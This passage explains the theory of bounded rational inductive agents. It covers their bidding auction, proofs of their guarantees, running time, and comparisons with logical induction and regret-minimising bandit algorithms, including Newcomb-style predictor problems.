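The designer has some freedom between these extremes. Larger allowances help the agent find a good hypothesis sooner, but they also pay for more tests of bad hypotheses after the agent has found the good one. Oesterheld told Filan that these two effects are the main influences on how quickly such an agent learns. The paper gives no general rate of learning, and none would be useful without an assumption about where the good hypotheses are on the list.

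### Proof that the agent does not overestimate

The agent's accounts prove the first half of the standard. Money enters the auction as allowances and rewards, and it leaves as winning bids. Each winning bid is also the agent's estimate for that round. After *T* rounds, therefore:

total wealth = total allowances + total rewards − total estimates.

The last two terms add up to −*L*(*T*), where *L*(*T*) is the agent's cumulative overestimation. Rearranging gives *L*(*T*) = total allowances − total wealth. No hypothesis is ever in debt, so total wealth is at least zero. *L*(*T*) therefore cannot exceed the total allowances. The allowances average zero per round in the limit, so the average overestimation is at most zero in the limit, as the standard requires.

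The ten completed rounds of the example agree with this. The agent's estimates add up to 6.683 and its rewards to 4.4, so it has overestimated by 2.283. The two hypotheses have received 3.661 in allowances and have 1.378 left, which is also a difference of 2.283. After ten rounds the agent is still overestimating by a lot, 0.228 per round. But even if it ran infinitely many hypotheses with the allowance 1/(*n*·*i*²), the allowances would total only about 24 after a million rounds, so it could overestimate by at most 0.000024 per round.

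### Proof that the agent covers every hypothesis

For the second half, the test set for any hypothesis that the agent rejects infinitely often is the rounds in which that hypothesis wins the auction. This test set is valid because the agent always follows the winner's recommendation.

Now consider a round *T* in which the agent rejects the hypothesis:

1. The hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, which is the highest bid. Its own bid must therefore be lower than its promise.
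2. A hypothesis bids less than its promise only when it cannot afford the promise. Its wealth is therefore below 1, since no promise exceeds 1.
3. Its wealth equals the allowances it has received plus its trading result, meaning the rewards it has earned minus the bids it has paid. Call the allowances before round *T* *S*(*T*). The trading result must then be below 1 − *S*(*T*).
4. As *T* grows, *S*(*T*) goes to infinity, so in the rounds of rejection the trading result goes to minus infinity.

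The definition of coverage requires the *record* to fall without limit. The record subtracts a hypothesis's promises from its earnings, while the trading result subtracts its bids. The printed proof calculates a hypothesis's wealth as if each winner paid its promise, but the auction charges only the capped bid. In the example, hypothesis 1 promises 0.9 in round 6 and pays 0.683. Over its first six wins it earns 2, pays 4.283 and promises 5.4, so its trading result is −2.283 and its record is −3.4.

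The equation in the printed proof should be an inequality, but the argument still proves the theorem because a bid is never higher than the promise behind it. The record is therefore never higher than the trading result, so if the trading result goes to minus infinity, the record does too. The hypothesis may win round *T* itself, but this can raise the record by at most 1, so the record is below 2 − *S*(*T*) in every round of rejection.

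The bound also shows that the tests never stop, because a hypothesis's record changes only when the agent tests it, and can fall without limit only if the agent tests it infinitely often. The same reasoning explains why the auction can work despite bad luck. A hypothesis that does better than it promises eventually earns more than it pays, and once its wealth stays above 1, the agent cannot reject it.

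### Running time

The agent could never finish a round if it had to run every hypothesis on an infinite list, so it ignores each hypothesis until it pays that hypothesis its first allowance. Until then, the hypothesis has no money and can't bid above 0, so the agent doesn't need to know what it recommends. Allowances that start late still meet the requirements, because the sum of 1/*n* is infinite even without any finite number of its first terms.

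Theorem 1 in the paper applies when a program can list the hypotheses one after another and each runs in time O(*g*(*t*)), where *g* grows at least as fast as the logarithm. Some algorithm then computes a BRIA for that list in time O(*g*(*t*)*q*(*t*)). The factor *q*(*t*) must go to infinity but may do so as slowly as one likes, provided that the agent can compute *q* in time O(*g*(*t*)). This factor covers the extra time needed for the growing number of active hypotheses and for the constants hidden in the O-notation, since one hypothesis may take 5·*g*(*t*) steps and another 5,000·*g*(*t*). The agent keeps *q* small by admitting hypotheses rarely and delaying the slowest ones. Finding the highest bid and updating the accounts adds little time.

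For instance, new hypotheses might join in rounds 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The number of active hypotheses then grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of *t*, and if they all take quadratic time with similar constants, the agent takes barely more than quadratic time. Filan called speeds of this kind "crazy fast". But the fifth hypothesis would not join until round 4,294,967,296. Suppose the agent has to decide whether a network contains three points that are all connected to one another. A hypothesis that checks every set of three points solves the problem in cubic time, but if it is fifth on the list, the agent can't benefit from it until that round. So a low running time in the limit doesn't mean the agent will do well soon.

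The extra factor *q*(*t*) cannot be removed altogether. By Theorem 2 in the paper, no BRIA for all O(*g*(*t*)) hypotheses runs in time O(*g*(*t*)), except in trivial problems. The contrarian hypothesis from the previous section, which promises 1 for an option that the agent is about to turn down, shows this.

The auction avoids this problem because it runs slightly slower than every hypothesis on its list. A hypothesis limited to O(*g*(*t*)) steps generally does not have time to compute which hypothesis will win. In addition, once a contrarian in the auction has a wealth of 1 and bids 1, it wins unless another hypothesis ties with it, and the agent then takes the option it recommends rather than turning it down. Together, the two theorems show that a BRIA for this class needs more than O(*g*(*t*)) time, and that multiplying *g*(*t*) by any factor that grows without limit gives enough time,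 however slowly the factor grows.

### Other ways of running the auction

In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum (1999) described an earlier learner, the Hayek Machine, in which programs bid for control. Baum reported that it solved harder problems in a simulated world of blocks than any previous learning algorithm.

The BRIA auction is a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which bidders don't see one another's bids and the winner pays its own bid. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this format mainly for simplicity. They say in a footnote that a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the next-highest bid, would work just as well, and that other formats could have somewhat different properties. For example, a combinatorial auction, in which participants bid on bundles of goods, might let the agent optimise across several decisions at once.

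The footnote contains no proof, and changing the price alone would break the argument above, which requires the winner's payment to equal the agent's estimate. Suppose an honest hypothesis promises 0.6 for the sure option and every other bid is 0, so the winner pays 0. If the agent states this price as its estimate, it rejects the honest hypothesis in every round without any evidence against it. If the agent states the winning bid instead, a hypothesis that promises 1 for the sure option, with a next-highest bid of 0.6, would pay 0.6 and earn 0.6 every time. It would never lose money, and the agent would go on estimating 1.

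Duplicating the bidders avoids this problem. If every bidder has a twin that bids the same amount, the second-highest bid equals the highest, so both formats charge the same price. A research summary on the website AIhub describes a second-price auction with duplicates, in which the bidders are themselves learners that try to increase their own profits. The second-price format suits such bidders because it makes honest bidding their best strategy. The hypotheses in a BRIA follow fixed rules and do not adjust their bids for profit. Honest bids prevail because the list includes hypotheses that bid honestly, so the usual reason for preferring a second-price auction is much weaker here.

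### How the auction differs from a logical inductor's market

The BRIA construction is partly inspired by logical induction, and both give money to a growing collection of simple programs. In a logical inductor, these programs are traders that buy and sell shares in sentences, and many traders can hold any amount of shares in the same sentence. In the BRIA auction, the programs are hypotheses that bid only for control of the current choice, and just one of them can win it.

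The market is also much harder to run. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and his co-authors build it from three components:

- **Budgeter** scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a fixed budget, whichever of the remaining possibilities turns out to be true.
- **TradingFirm** adds all the traders together into a single large trader. It includes a copy of each trader with a budget of 1, another with a budget of 2, and so on. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*).
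- **MarketMaker** looks at how the large trader would respond to any set of prices. It then chooses prices at which that trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) on day *n*.

These gains add up to no more than 1 over all days, so the large trader cannot exploit the market. TradingFirm is built to exploit any market that one of its members could exploit, so no member can exploit this market either. The traders need no allowances, because a trader that exploits the market loses only a limited sum along the way, and one of its copies has a large enough budget to cover that. A hypothesis in the auction, by contrast, may need new money infinitely often, because the agent has to keep testing a hypothesis for as long as it keeps rejecting it.

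The hard part is finding the prices. Suppose there is only one sentence, and the large trader buys below 50 cents, sells above it and trades less and less as the price approaches it. MarketMaker should set the price at 50 cents, where the trader does nothing. If the trader would buy at any price, MarketMaker should charge a full dollar, so that the trader can't profit even if the sentence is true. With many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist as long as the orders change continuously with the prices. The theorem doesn't provide the prices, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until one works.

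The auction needs no such search, because a hypothesis's bid does not depend on what the others bid in that round. The agent runs the active hypotheses and picks the highest bid from a short list. Oesterheld told Filan this was the main reason for the difference in speed. As Filan remembered it, the published logical inductor takes doubly exponential time, something like 2 to the power of 2 to the *x*.

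The market's output is correspondingly richer. It prices many sentences each day, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these prices converge to a coherent probability distribution. In the limit, a sentence never costs more than a sentence it implies, and the prices of two mutually exclusive sentences never total more than a dollar. A sentence that the background theory can neither prove nor refute keeps a price strictly between zero and a dollar. The BRIA auction produces only one estimate per round, for the option the agent takes. The standard does not require the agent to value the other options or to make its estimates in different rounds consistent with each other.

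A BRIA's answers also don't settle down the way a logical inductor's prices do. Suppose the agent has to name, every day, the highest price it would pay for a ticket that is worth a dollar if a coin lands heads. It should learn to say 50 cents, and the fraction of days on which it does approaches 1. But Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the agent will also give every other answer infinitely often, because it has to keep testing the hypotheses that recommend those answers. However long it has been learning, it will still offer a full dollar for the ticket on some days. One can ask a BRIA about beliefs by having it choose among a hundred possible probabilities, but its answers won't have the guarantees of a logical inductor's prices. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified standard could imply that kind of coherence.

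The paper's conjecture that logical inductors with added randomness could yield BRIAs also covers pseudo-randomness, meaning choices that a deterministic program makes but that nobody with limited computing power can predict. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent would have to try options it usually rejects so that the market settles some bets on them. To meet the BRIA standard, it would have to keep experimenting forever, but in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, much as the auction does with its tests. The paper does not prove that such a construction works.

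## Working out what the agent will earn

To show that a BRIA will earn at least a certain amount on average, one only has to write down a single hypothesis that promises this amount and keeps its promise. Every reward guarantee in the 2023 paper rests on a proof of this kind:

1. Describe a hypothesis that recommends the good option and promises what the option will pay. Check that the agent's class contains it.
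2. Show that the hypothesis's record cannot fall without limit, whichever rounds the agent picks for its tests.
3. Conclude from coverage that the agent rejects the hypothesis only finitely often. In all other rounds, the agent's estimate is at least as high as the promise.
4. Use the ban on overestimation. In the limit, the agent's average reward is at least its average estimate, and so at least the average promise.

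Suppose a hypothesis always promises a reward of 0.6. Over the first million rounds, the agent rejects it 50 times and overestimates its own rewards by 24 in total. Without rejections, the agent's estimates would add up to at least 600,000. Each rejection lowers that minimum by less than 1, so the estimates add up to at least 599,950 and the rewards to at least 599,926, an average of at least 0.599926 per round. The number of rejections eventually stops growing, and the total overestimation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so any shortfall from 0.6 in the average reward shrinks toward zero.

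The agent can earn this much without following the hypothesis. It may find another option that pays 0.6 or more, and the argument only gives a lower bound on its average reward.

### An option with a guaranteed payoff

The simplest application is Theorem 3 in the paper. Suppose every menu contains an option *aₜ* that pays at least *Lₜ* whenever the agent takes it. Suppose also that an efficient program can pick *aₜ* out of the menu and compute *Lₜ*. A BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses then earns at least the average of the *Lₜ* in the limit. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a round after which

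(1/*T*) Σ *rₜ* ≥ (1/*T*) Σ *Lₜ* − ε, with both sums running over rounds 1 to *T*.

The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends *aₜ* and promises *Lₜ*. The agent can test this hypothesis only by taking *aₜ*, which yields at least *Lₜ*, so no test lowers the hypothesis's record. The agent must therefore eventually stop rejecting it, and the rest of the proof follows from this.

The guaranteed amount can change from round to round, and it can be 0 in rounds without a good option. But the theorem bounds only the average over all rounds, not the average within each kind of round. If the guarantee is 0.2 in even rounds and 0.8 in odd rounds, the agent must average at least 0.5. If it earned 0.7 in even rounds, it could earn as little as 0.3 in odd rounds without contradicting the theorem.

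### How far this protects against money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable to an agent but together leave it poorer. Philosophers often treat vulnerability to money pumps as a sign of irrationality. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret Theorem 3 as a form of immunity to them, since an agent that has the option of a guaranteed payoff will on average earn at least that much.

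Suppose a trader offers the agent a deal in every round, and a reward of 0.5 means that the agent's wealth stays the same. Refusing always pays 0.5, so the agent must average at least 0.5 in the limit. The trader therefore cannot keep taking a cent per round on average. But the trader can still win a cent in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which adds up to an unlimited sum. The agent's guarantee allows this because these losses average zero per round in the limit.

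The protection also fails when a deal affects later rounds. Suppose a safe option pays 0.6 at first. A bait always pays 0.01 more than the safe option, but each time the agent takes the bait, the safe payment drops by 0.01 in all later rounds, until it reaches 0. An agent that always refused the bait would earn 0.6 forever. But a hypothesis that recommends the bait and promises its exact payoff always keeps its promise, so a BRIA has to accept that promise in all but finitely many rounds. After 60 baits, the safe option pays nothing and the bait pays 0.01. Theorem 3 still holds, because it compares the agent's rewards with the guarantees the agent was offered, and these have fallen to 0.

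### Betting on digits of π

The same method works for options whose payoffs the agent cannot compute in time. Suppose that in round *t* the agent chooses between a sure payment *xₜ* and a bet that pays the 2^*t*-th binary digit of π. The position doubles every round, so the bet concerns roughly the millionth digit in round 20 and the trillionth in round 40. An agent whose computing time grows like a power of *t* soon cannot compute the digit before choosing, provided that, as in the earlier π example, no shortcut exists for guessing remote digits. The example also assumes that half the digits are ones in the long run.

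Suppose a hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly *xₜ*. Its record is 0 on every test set, so the agent must estimate at least *xₜ* in all but finitely many rounds. This requirement alone still allows the agent to take the sure payment every time, even when *xₜ* is only 0.1.

Now add a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 1/2 − ε for some small ε > 0. If the agent can't predict the digits, its choice of test rounds is unrelated to their values. The tests then yield 1/2 on average, and the record rises by about ε per test. If the agent kept rejecting the hypothesis, coverage would require infinitely many tests, and these would push the record up without limit instead of down. The agent must therefore estimate at least 1/2 − ε from some round on. An agent that covers such hypotheses for arbitrarily small ε must estimate at least 1/2 in the limit.

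Together, the two kinds of hypothesis force the estimate up to the larger of 1/2 and *xₜ*. Since the agent does not overestimate, it must also earn at least that much on average. The table shows what happens when the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7.

| | Rounds with *xₜ* = 0.3 | Rounds with *xₜ* = 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise for the sure payment | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Promise for the digit, as ε shrinks to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
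| Lowest estimate the agent can keep | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

An agent that followed only one of these hypotheses would average 0.5. To reach 0.6, it has to bet on the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and take the payment when it is 0.7. Neither hypothesis recommends this combination, but the agent has to learn it because each hypothesis promises more than the other in half of the rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the agent must make the better choice with limit frequency 1, meaning that the share of rounds in which it does so approaches 100%. This holds if *xₜ* stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2. If *xₜ* instead approaches 1/2 from below, an agent that always takes the sure payment loses less and less per round, and its average reward still approaches 1/2. Such an agent meets the guarantee on rewards even though it always makes the worse choice.

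### Defining unpredictable payoffs

The digits of π are fixed, so they are not random in the usual sense. Making the argument precise requires a definition of "unpredictable" that applies to a fixed sequence and accounts for limits on computing power. The paper adapts a definition that goes back to Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church, in which a sequence counts as random if no gambling system can pick out a favourable part of it.

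Let *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on be a sequence of payoffs with claimed means *μ*₁, *μ*₂, *μ*₃ and so on. A selection rule is a program that decides in each round, before the payoff is known, whether to include that round in a set *S*. It may use all information available at the time. The sequence is *boundedly von Mises–Wald–Church random* for a given time limit if, for every infinite set *S* that a selection rule can pick within that limit,

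(1/|*S*ₜ|) Σ (*yₛ* − *μₛ*) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

Here *S*ₜ contains the members of *S* up to round *t*, and the sum runs over all *s* in *S*ₜ. So the average payoff in the selected rounds must approach the average of the claimed means.

The printed Definition 8 must be missing a division by |*S*ₜ|, the number of tests. Without it, even a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 would fail the condition, because each term of the sum is 1/2 or −1/2 and so the sum can never converge to 0. The proof of Theorem 4 in the appendix does include the division.

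The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has an average of 1/2, but it isn't random in this sense, because a rule that selects the even rounds gives only ones. The available information may also include hints in the menu itself. In the paper's example, an option's description mentions that the trillionth digit of π is 2, so the agent can predict a digit it could not have computed.

### The agent's computing budget

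With this definition, the π argument becomes Theorem 4. Suppose the agent covers every efficiently computable hypothesis and runs in time O(*b*(*t*)), including the time it takes to decide which hypotheses it is testing. (The paper writes *h*(*t*) for *b*(*t*).) Suppose also that every menu contains an option *aₜ* whose payoffs, in the rounds when the agent takes it, are random for the time limit O(*b*(*t*)) with means *μₜ*. If an efficient program can compute the means, the agent earns at least the average of the *μₜ* in the limit.

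The payoffs must be too hard to predict even within the agent's computing budget, which has to be larger than that of the hypotheses it judges (Theorem 2). Otherwise the agent, which chooses its own tests, could choose ones that are unfair to a hypothesis. Suppose the agent could compute the digits of π in time. It could take a sure payment of 0.1 in almost every round and test the digit hypothesis only occasionally, always when the digit was 0. Each test would lower the hypothesis's record by almost 1/2, so the agent could reject it forever and keep earning about 0.1, although betting on the digit would earn 1/2 on average.

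The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends *aₜ* and promises *μₜ* − ε, or 0 if that number is negative. We can ignore rounds in which it promises 0, because a test in those rounds can never lower its record. The agent selected the remaining test rounds within its own time limit, so the average difference between payoff and mean in those rounds approaches 0. The record divided by the number of tests therefore approaches ε. Because ε is positive, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

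The small margin ε matters because this kind of randomness constrains only long-run averages. In 1939, Jean Ville constructed a sequence that counts as random by this definition but in which one of the two digits never falls behind the other. If 1 is the digit that never gets ahead, a hypothesis that promises exactly 1/2 might never get its record above zero. If it promises 1/2 − ε instead, its record gains an extra ε per test, which eventually outweighs the lag because the lag per test tends to zero. Mathematicians generally consider von Mises–Wald–Church randomness a weak notion, but assuming only weak randomness of the payoffs makes the theorem apply to more sequences.

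As printed, Theorem 4 also omits Theorem 3's condition that an efficient program can pick *aₜ* out of the menu. The proof depends on this condition, because without it the hypothesis that recommends *aₜ* might not belong to the class.

### Coin tosses and betting strategies

Theorem 8 gives the same result for payoffs that are random in the ordinary sense. If the payoffs of *aₜ* are independent draws with efficiently computable means, and an efficient program can identify *aₜ*, then the agent earns at least the average of the means with probability 1. Here the law of large numbers replaces the definition above. The result holds however much computing power the agent has, because no amount of computing can predict a truly random draw.

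If an efficient program can compute the means of several lotteries on a menu, *aₜ* can be the one with the highest mean. The agent then earns at least as much as someone who always takes that lottery. So a BRIA learns to do as well as an agent that maximises expected reward wherever the expectations are easy to compute, although the definition of a BRIA doesn't involve expected reward.

Theorem 9 replaces selection rules with betting strategies. Payoffs are 0 or 1, and a bettor stakes part of their money on the next payoff at even odds. If no strategy computable within the agent's time limit can make unlimited money, a BRIA with an option that has these payoffs earns at least 1/2 on average. The proof shows that if the agent earned less, a bettor could make unlimited money by betting on 0 in the rounds in which the agent tests the digit hypothesis. For instance, if only 45 of every 100 tests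 pay 1, a bettor who stakes a tenth of their money on 0 in each test multiplies it by about 1.65 over 100 tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues call this condition Schnorr randomness, after the mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr. Without the time limit, it is what *Randomness and Differentiability* (2011) defines as *computable* randomness. Schnorr randomness in the textbook sense is weaker, because it rules out only strategies whose winnings grow at a computable rate, as *The Arithmetical Complexity of Dimension and Randomness* explains. The theorem needs the stronger condition, which is the one Oesterheld and colleagues state. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) describes a sequence, found by Yongge Wang, that is Schnorr random in the textbook sense but from which a computable rule selects almost only ones. With the zeros and ones swapped, an agent could run its tests in exactly the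 rounds that pay 0.

### When no hypothesis can find the good option

All four theorems require some hypothesis in the class to recommend the good option and estimate its value roughly correctly. Suppose each option is a route through a list of cities, shorter routes earn higher rewards, and the list grows from round to round. The best route in every round is worth 0.9, but no efficient program finds it. If a quick method finds routes worth at least 0.7, and a hypothesis recommends those routes and promises a reward of 0.7, the agent must earn at least 0.7 on average, but the theorems don't guarantee that it earns more.

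Admitting slower hypotheses might raise the lower bound on what the agent earns, but the agent would need more computing time. Theorem 4 would also cover fewer payoff sequences, because a more powerful agent can predict more of them, and those it can predict don't count as random for it.

### How long the agent takes to learn

The theorems don't state how many rounds the agent needs before its average reward gets close to the floor. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that you can work out a rate by making assumptions about a particular agent. He compared the wait for a good hypothesis to results showing that learners with a prior learn faster the more weight they initially give to the right theory. In the auction, the time at which a hypothesis starts to receive money plays a role similar to that initial weight.

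An example shows how much the allowance schedule matters. Suppose one option always pays 0.5 and another always pays 0.9. The first hypothesis on the list recommends the 0.5 option and promises 0.5, and it wins the opening tie. A later hypothesis recommends the 0.9 option and promises 0.9, and all others promise nothing. The better hypothesis must save slightly more than 0.5 from its allowances to win its first round. It then earns 0.9, so it can bid 0.9 from then on. The table gives the number of rounds it has to save under two schedules that meet the auction's requirements.

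| Place of the better hypothesis | Allowance 1/(*n*·*i*²) | Allowance 1/(√*n*·*i*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4 | 3 |
| 3rd | 51 | 9 |
| 5th | about 150,000 | 49 |
| 10th | about 3 × 10²¹ | 662 |

On the usual schedule, an agent that made a billion choices per second would need almost 100,000 years to discover the better option if the hypothesis that recommends it were tenth on the list. The more generous schedule cuts this to 662 rounds, but it also allows many more tests of bad hypotheses. With an infinite list, its allowances add up to about 3,290 over a million rounds, which raises the bound on the agent's average overestimation from 0.000024 to about 0.0033 per round.

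The agent keeps testing even after a good hypothesis takes over, so only the share of rounds in which it makes the right choice converges. Oesterheld noted that the literature on regret calls this convergence in frequencies, as opposed to the stronger convergence in iterates, in which the choices themselves converge.

### Rewards that arrive later

Giving the agent credit for later effects would require changing what the hypotheses promise. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that the hypotheses could estimate *discounted* reward, where a reward of 1 is worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow, 0.81 the day after and so on. The winner of a round would then receive its payment gradually. For example, the winner of round 100 would still get a tiny amount in round 1,000. Oesterheld thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail.

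The main difficulty he saw is that the agent's tests can interrupt a plan. A hypothesis may have a good plan for the next 100 steps, but a bad hypothesis can outbid it at step 50 and ruin the plan. If a plan earns its reward only when all 100 steps succeed, and each step has a 1% chance of interruption, it succeeds about 37% of the time. A hypothesis that doesn't overpromise can then promise only about 37% of the plan's full reward, and may lose the auction to a hypothesis with a worse but shorter plan.

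One could instead let a hypothesis buy control of a whole sequence of actions. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum comment based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, describes two problems with this. If the owner never has to sell that control, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy up actions far into the future and use the steady income to keep rivals out. If the owner has to sell to any higher bidder, a rival can wait and buy only the plans that are going well.

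In the comment's example, an action leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder should be willing to bid up to 10 for it. But after heads, a "hyena" offers slightly more than 10 and takes the contract. The sensible bidder now gets about 10 for heads and 5 for tails, an average of about 7.5, and will bid no more than that. An alternative action worth only 8 would then win the auction.

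Letting bidders set different prices for heads and tails would keep the hyena out, but every bidder would have to track details that don't affect the expected value. The comment also discusses a separate prediction market to supply accurate beliefs about how plans are going. Tying this market too closely to the auction might bring back the problem with logical inductors, in which the agent never takes an option that the market wrongly rates as bad.

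## Facing an environment that predicts the agent

A BRIA's guarantee from options with a sure reward still holds when other rewards depend on a prediction of its choice. Oesterheld and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. In every round, the agent chooses between a sure option, which is worth 1/2, and a trick option. The environment sets the trick option's value by running a copy of the agent's program on the same problem. The trick option is worth 1 if the copy takes the sure option and 0 if it takes the trick option.

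No deterministic agent can both know every logical truth and always take the better option when one of its options is the trick option. If the agent's program chooses the sure option, the trick option is worth 1, so the agent must take the trick option. If the program chooses the trick option, that option is worth 0, so the agent must take the sure option. Both cases are contradictory, because the agent does whatever its program chooses.

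A BRIA learns to take the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that always recommends this option and promises 1/2 yields exactly that reward, so the agent must average at least 1/2 in the limit. A deterministic agent gets 0 whenever it takes the trick option, because the copy takes it too, so taking it more often would bring the average below 1/2.

Another hypothesis may recommend the trick option and promise 1. Each test lowers its record by 1, which gives the agent enough reason to keep rejecting it. The trick option is worth 1 only in rounds when the agent doesn't choose it. The BRIA standard doesn't use the value of unchosen options, and the agent never needs to predict its own choice.

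### Regret: comparing the agent with the best expert

Most work on adversarial bandit problems counts the rewards of options the agent didn't choose. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) assumes that an adversary assigns a reward to every option in every round. Experts recommend options to the learner but don't promise any reward. The learner's regret is the total reward it would have earned by following the best expert, minus the total it did earn, with the assigned rewards held fixed.

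A learner minimises regret successfully if its average regret per round goes to zero or below. This is called Hannan-consistency when it holds with probability 1 and regret is measured against the best single option. Like the BRIA standard, regret minimisation allows for limited computing power, because one can restrict the experts to strategies the learner can compute.

No deterministic learner can meet this standard in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One can compare such a learner over 1,000 rounds with two experts, one who always recommends the sure option and one who always recommends the trick option. The trick option is worth 1 exactly when the learner takes the sure option.

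| Rounds in which the learner takes the sure option | Learner earns | "Always sure" would earn | "Always trick" would earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 750 | 375 | 500 | 750 | 375 |
| 500 | 250 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

A deterministic learner can get its regret as low as 250, or 1/4 per round, but only by taking the trick option half the time and giving up half of what it could have earned. A BRIA ends up near the top row of the table, which has the highest reward and also the highest regret. Whether that regret matters depends on whether "always trick" could really have earned 1,000, and an agent that always took the trick option would have earned nothing.

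### Private randomness

A learner can escape the impossibility by tossing coins that the environment cannot foresee. Auer and his co-authors designed an algorithm for this, called Exp4. It gives each expert a weight and repeats the following steps:

1. Combine the experts' recommendations in proportion to their weights, and add a small probability of taking any option at random.
2. Draw an option from the resulting probabilities and observe its reward.
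3. Divide this reward by the probability with which the learner took the option, and count 0 for every other option.
4. Raise the weights of the experts whose advice scores well on these adjusted rewards.

The division in step 3 corrects for how rarely the learner tries some options. Suppose an option is worth 0.5 and the learner takes it a tenth of the time. Dividing 0.5 by 0.1 gives 5, so the option counts as 5 in a tenth of the rounds and as 0 in the rest, which averages 0.5. The learner's estimate for every option is right on average, provided each option really had a value in each round.

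Auer and colleagues prove a bound on expected regret of about 2.6√(*TK* ln *N*) after *T* rounds with *K* options and *N* experts. The bound requires a well-chosen rate of random experiments and one expert that recommends all options equally. For two options and 1,000 experts, the expected regret over a million rounds is at most about 9,700, or less than 0.01 per round. With a million experts, the bound rises only to about 13,800. The BRIA theory has no comparable general rate.

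If the environment in the Simplified Adversarial Offer runs the copy of the program with its own coin tosses, the copy takes the sure option with the same probability *q* as the agent, and the trick option is worth *q* on average. At *q* = 1/2, both options are worth 1/2, so neither expert could do better than the learner, which earns 1/2 per round, as much as a BRIA.

For this solution to work, only the current coin toss has to stay secret. Auer and colleagues say that their results extend to an adversary who knows the learner's strategy and all its past draws, though they leave the lengthy check to the reader. According to *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits*, a learner that follows experts must randomise to protect itself, unless its options form a continuous range and its losses are convex.

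Oesterheld and his co-authors concede that artificial agents can almost always randomise in private. To predict such an agent's choice, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its machine and any unpredictable input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. Their remaining objection is philosophical. They want a theory of choice to assume as little as possible about the problem, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on situations without private randomness being currently rare. Oesterheld told Filan that he could perhaps live with that dependence.

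Private randomness answers the objection that low regret is unachievable, but it gives less protection against an environment that reacts to the randomising itself. Suppose both options pay 0 whenever the agent's program randomises, and otherwise the payoffs are those of the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Exp4 gives every option some probability in every round, so it never earns anything, whereas a deterministic BRIA earns 1/2. Exp4's regret is still 0, because both options pay 0 in every round it plays.

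### When low regret means low reward

Oesterheld's main complaint is that regret evaluates the options a learner takes while holding fixed the probabilities with which the learner took them, even if those probabilities determine how much every option is worth. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, illustrates this. In the usual version, a reliable predictor puts $1 million into a closed box if she expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expects the player to also take a second box, which holds $1,000.

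The paper's version has two options and a predictor who knows the probability *p* with which the agent takes the first. The first option is worth 1/4 + *p*/2, and the second is always worth *p*/4 more than the first. The agent's expected reward is the value of the first option, plus the extra *p*/4 whenever it takes the second:

1/4 + *p*/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)/4.

The second option is never worse, so the best expert always recommends it and would earn 1/4 + 3*p*/4. Subtracting the agent's expected reward leaves a regret of *p*²/4.

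| Probability *p* of the first option | First option is worth | Second option is worth | Agent's expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.422 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.672 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Reward and regret both rise with *p*. A learner's average regret can go to zero only if *p* goes to zero on average, and its average reward then falls to 1/4, the lowest in the table. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4. Judging agents by the competitive ratio, which is the best option's value divided by the agent's reward, favors the same poor choices as judging them by regret.

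Oesterheld gave Filan a more extreme case. For each percentage point of probability that an agent gives to choosing the left box, the environment puts a million dollars into each box. It then adds a single extra dollar to the right box. Always choosing left earns $100 million, and always choosing right earns $1. But an agent that chooses left regrets missing the extra dollar, so a learner that minimises regret has to end up choosing right.

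In a further variant, the first option is still worth 1/4 + *p*/2, but now so is the second. Every learner then has zero regret, even one that always takes the second option and earns a third of what it could, so regret gives no guidance here.

For a deterministic BRIA, *p* is either 0 or 1 in any round, so the agent gets 3/4 whenever it takes the first option and 1/4 whenever it takes the second. When a hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 3/4, the agent receives that reward, so it learns to take the first option in a share of rounds that approaches 100%. It never gets the reward of 1 in the bottom row, because the predictor also foresees each test of the second option.

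This result depends on how the agent runs its tests. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the second option, and tests the first by taking it with probability 1%. The predictor sees *p* = 0.01, so these tests yield only 0.255, and a hypothesis that promises 3/4 for the first option appears badly wrong. The payoff that the theorem guarantees such an agent is no more than 1/4.

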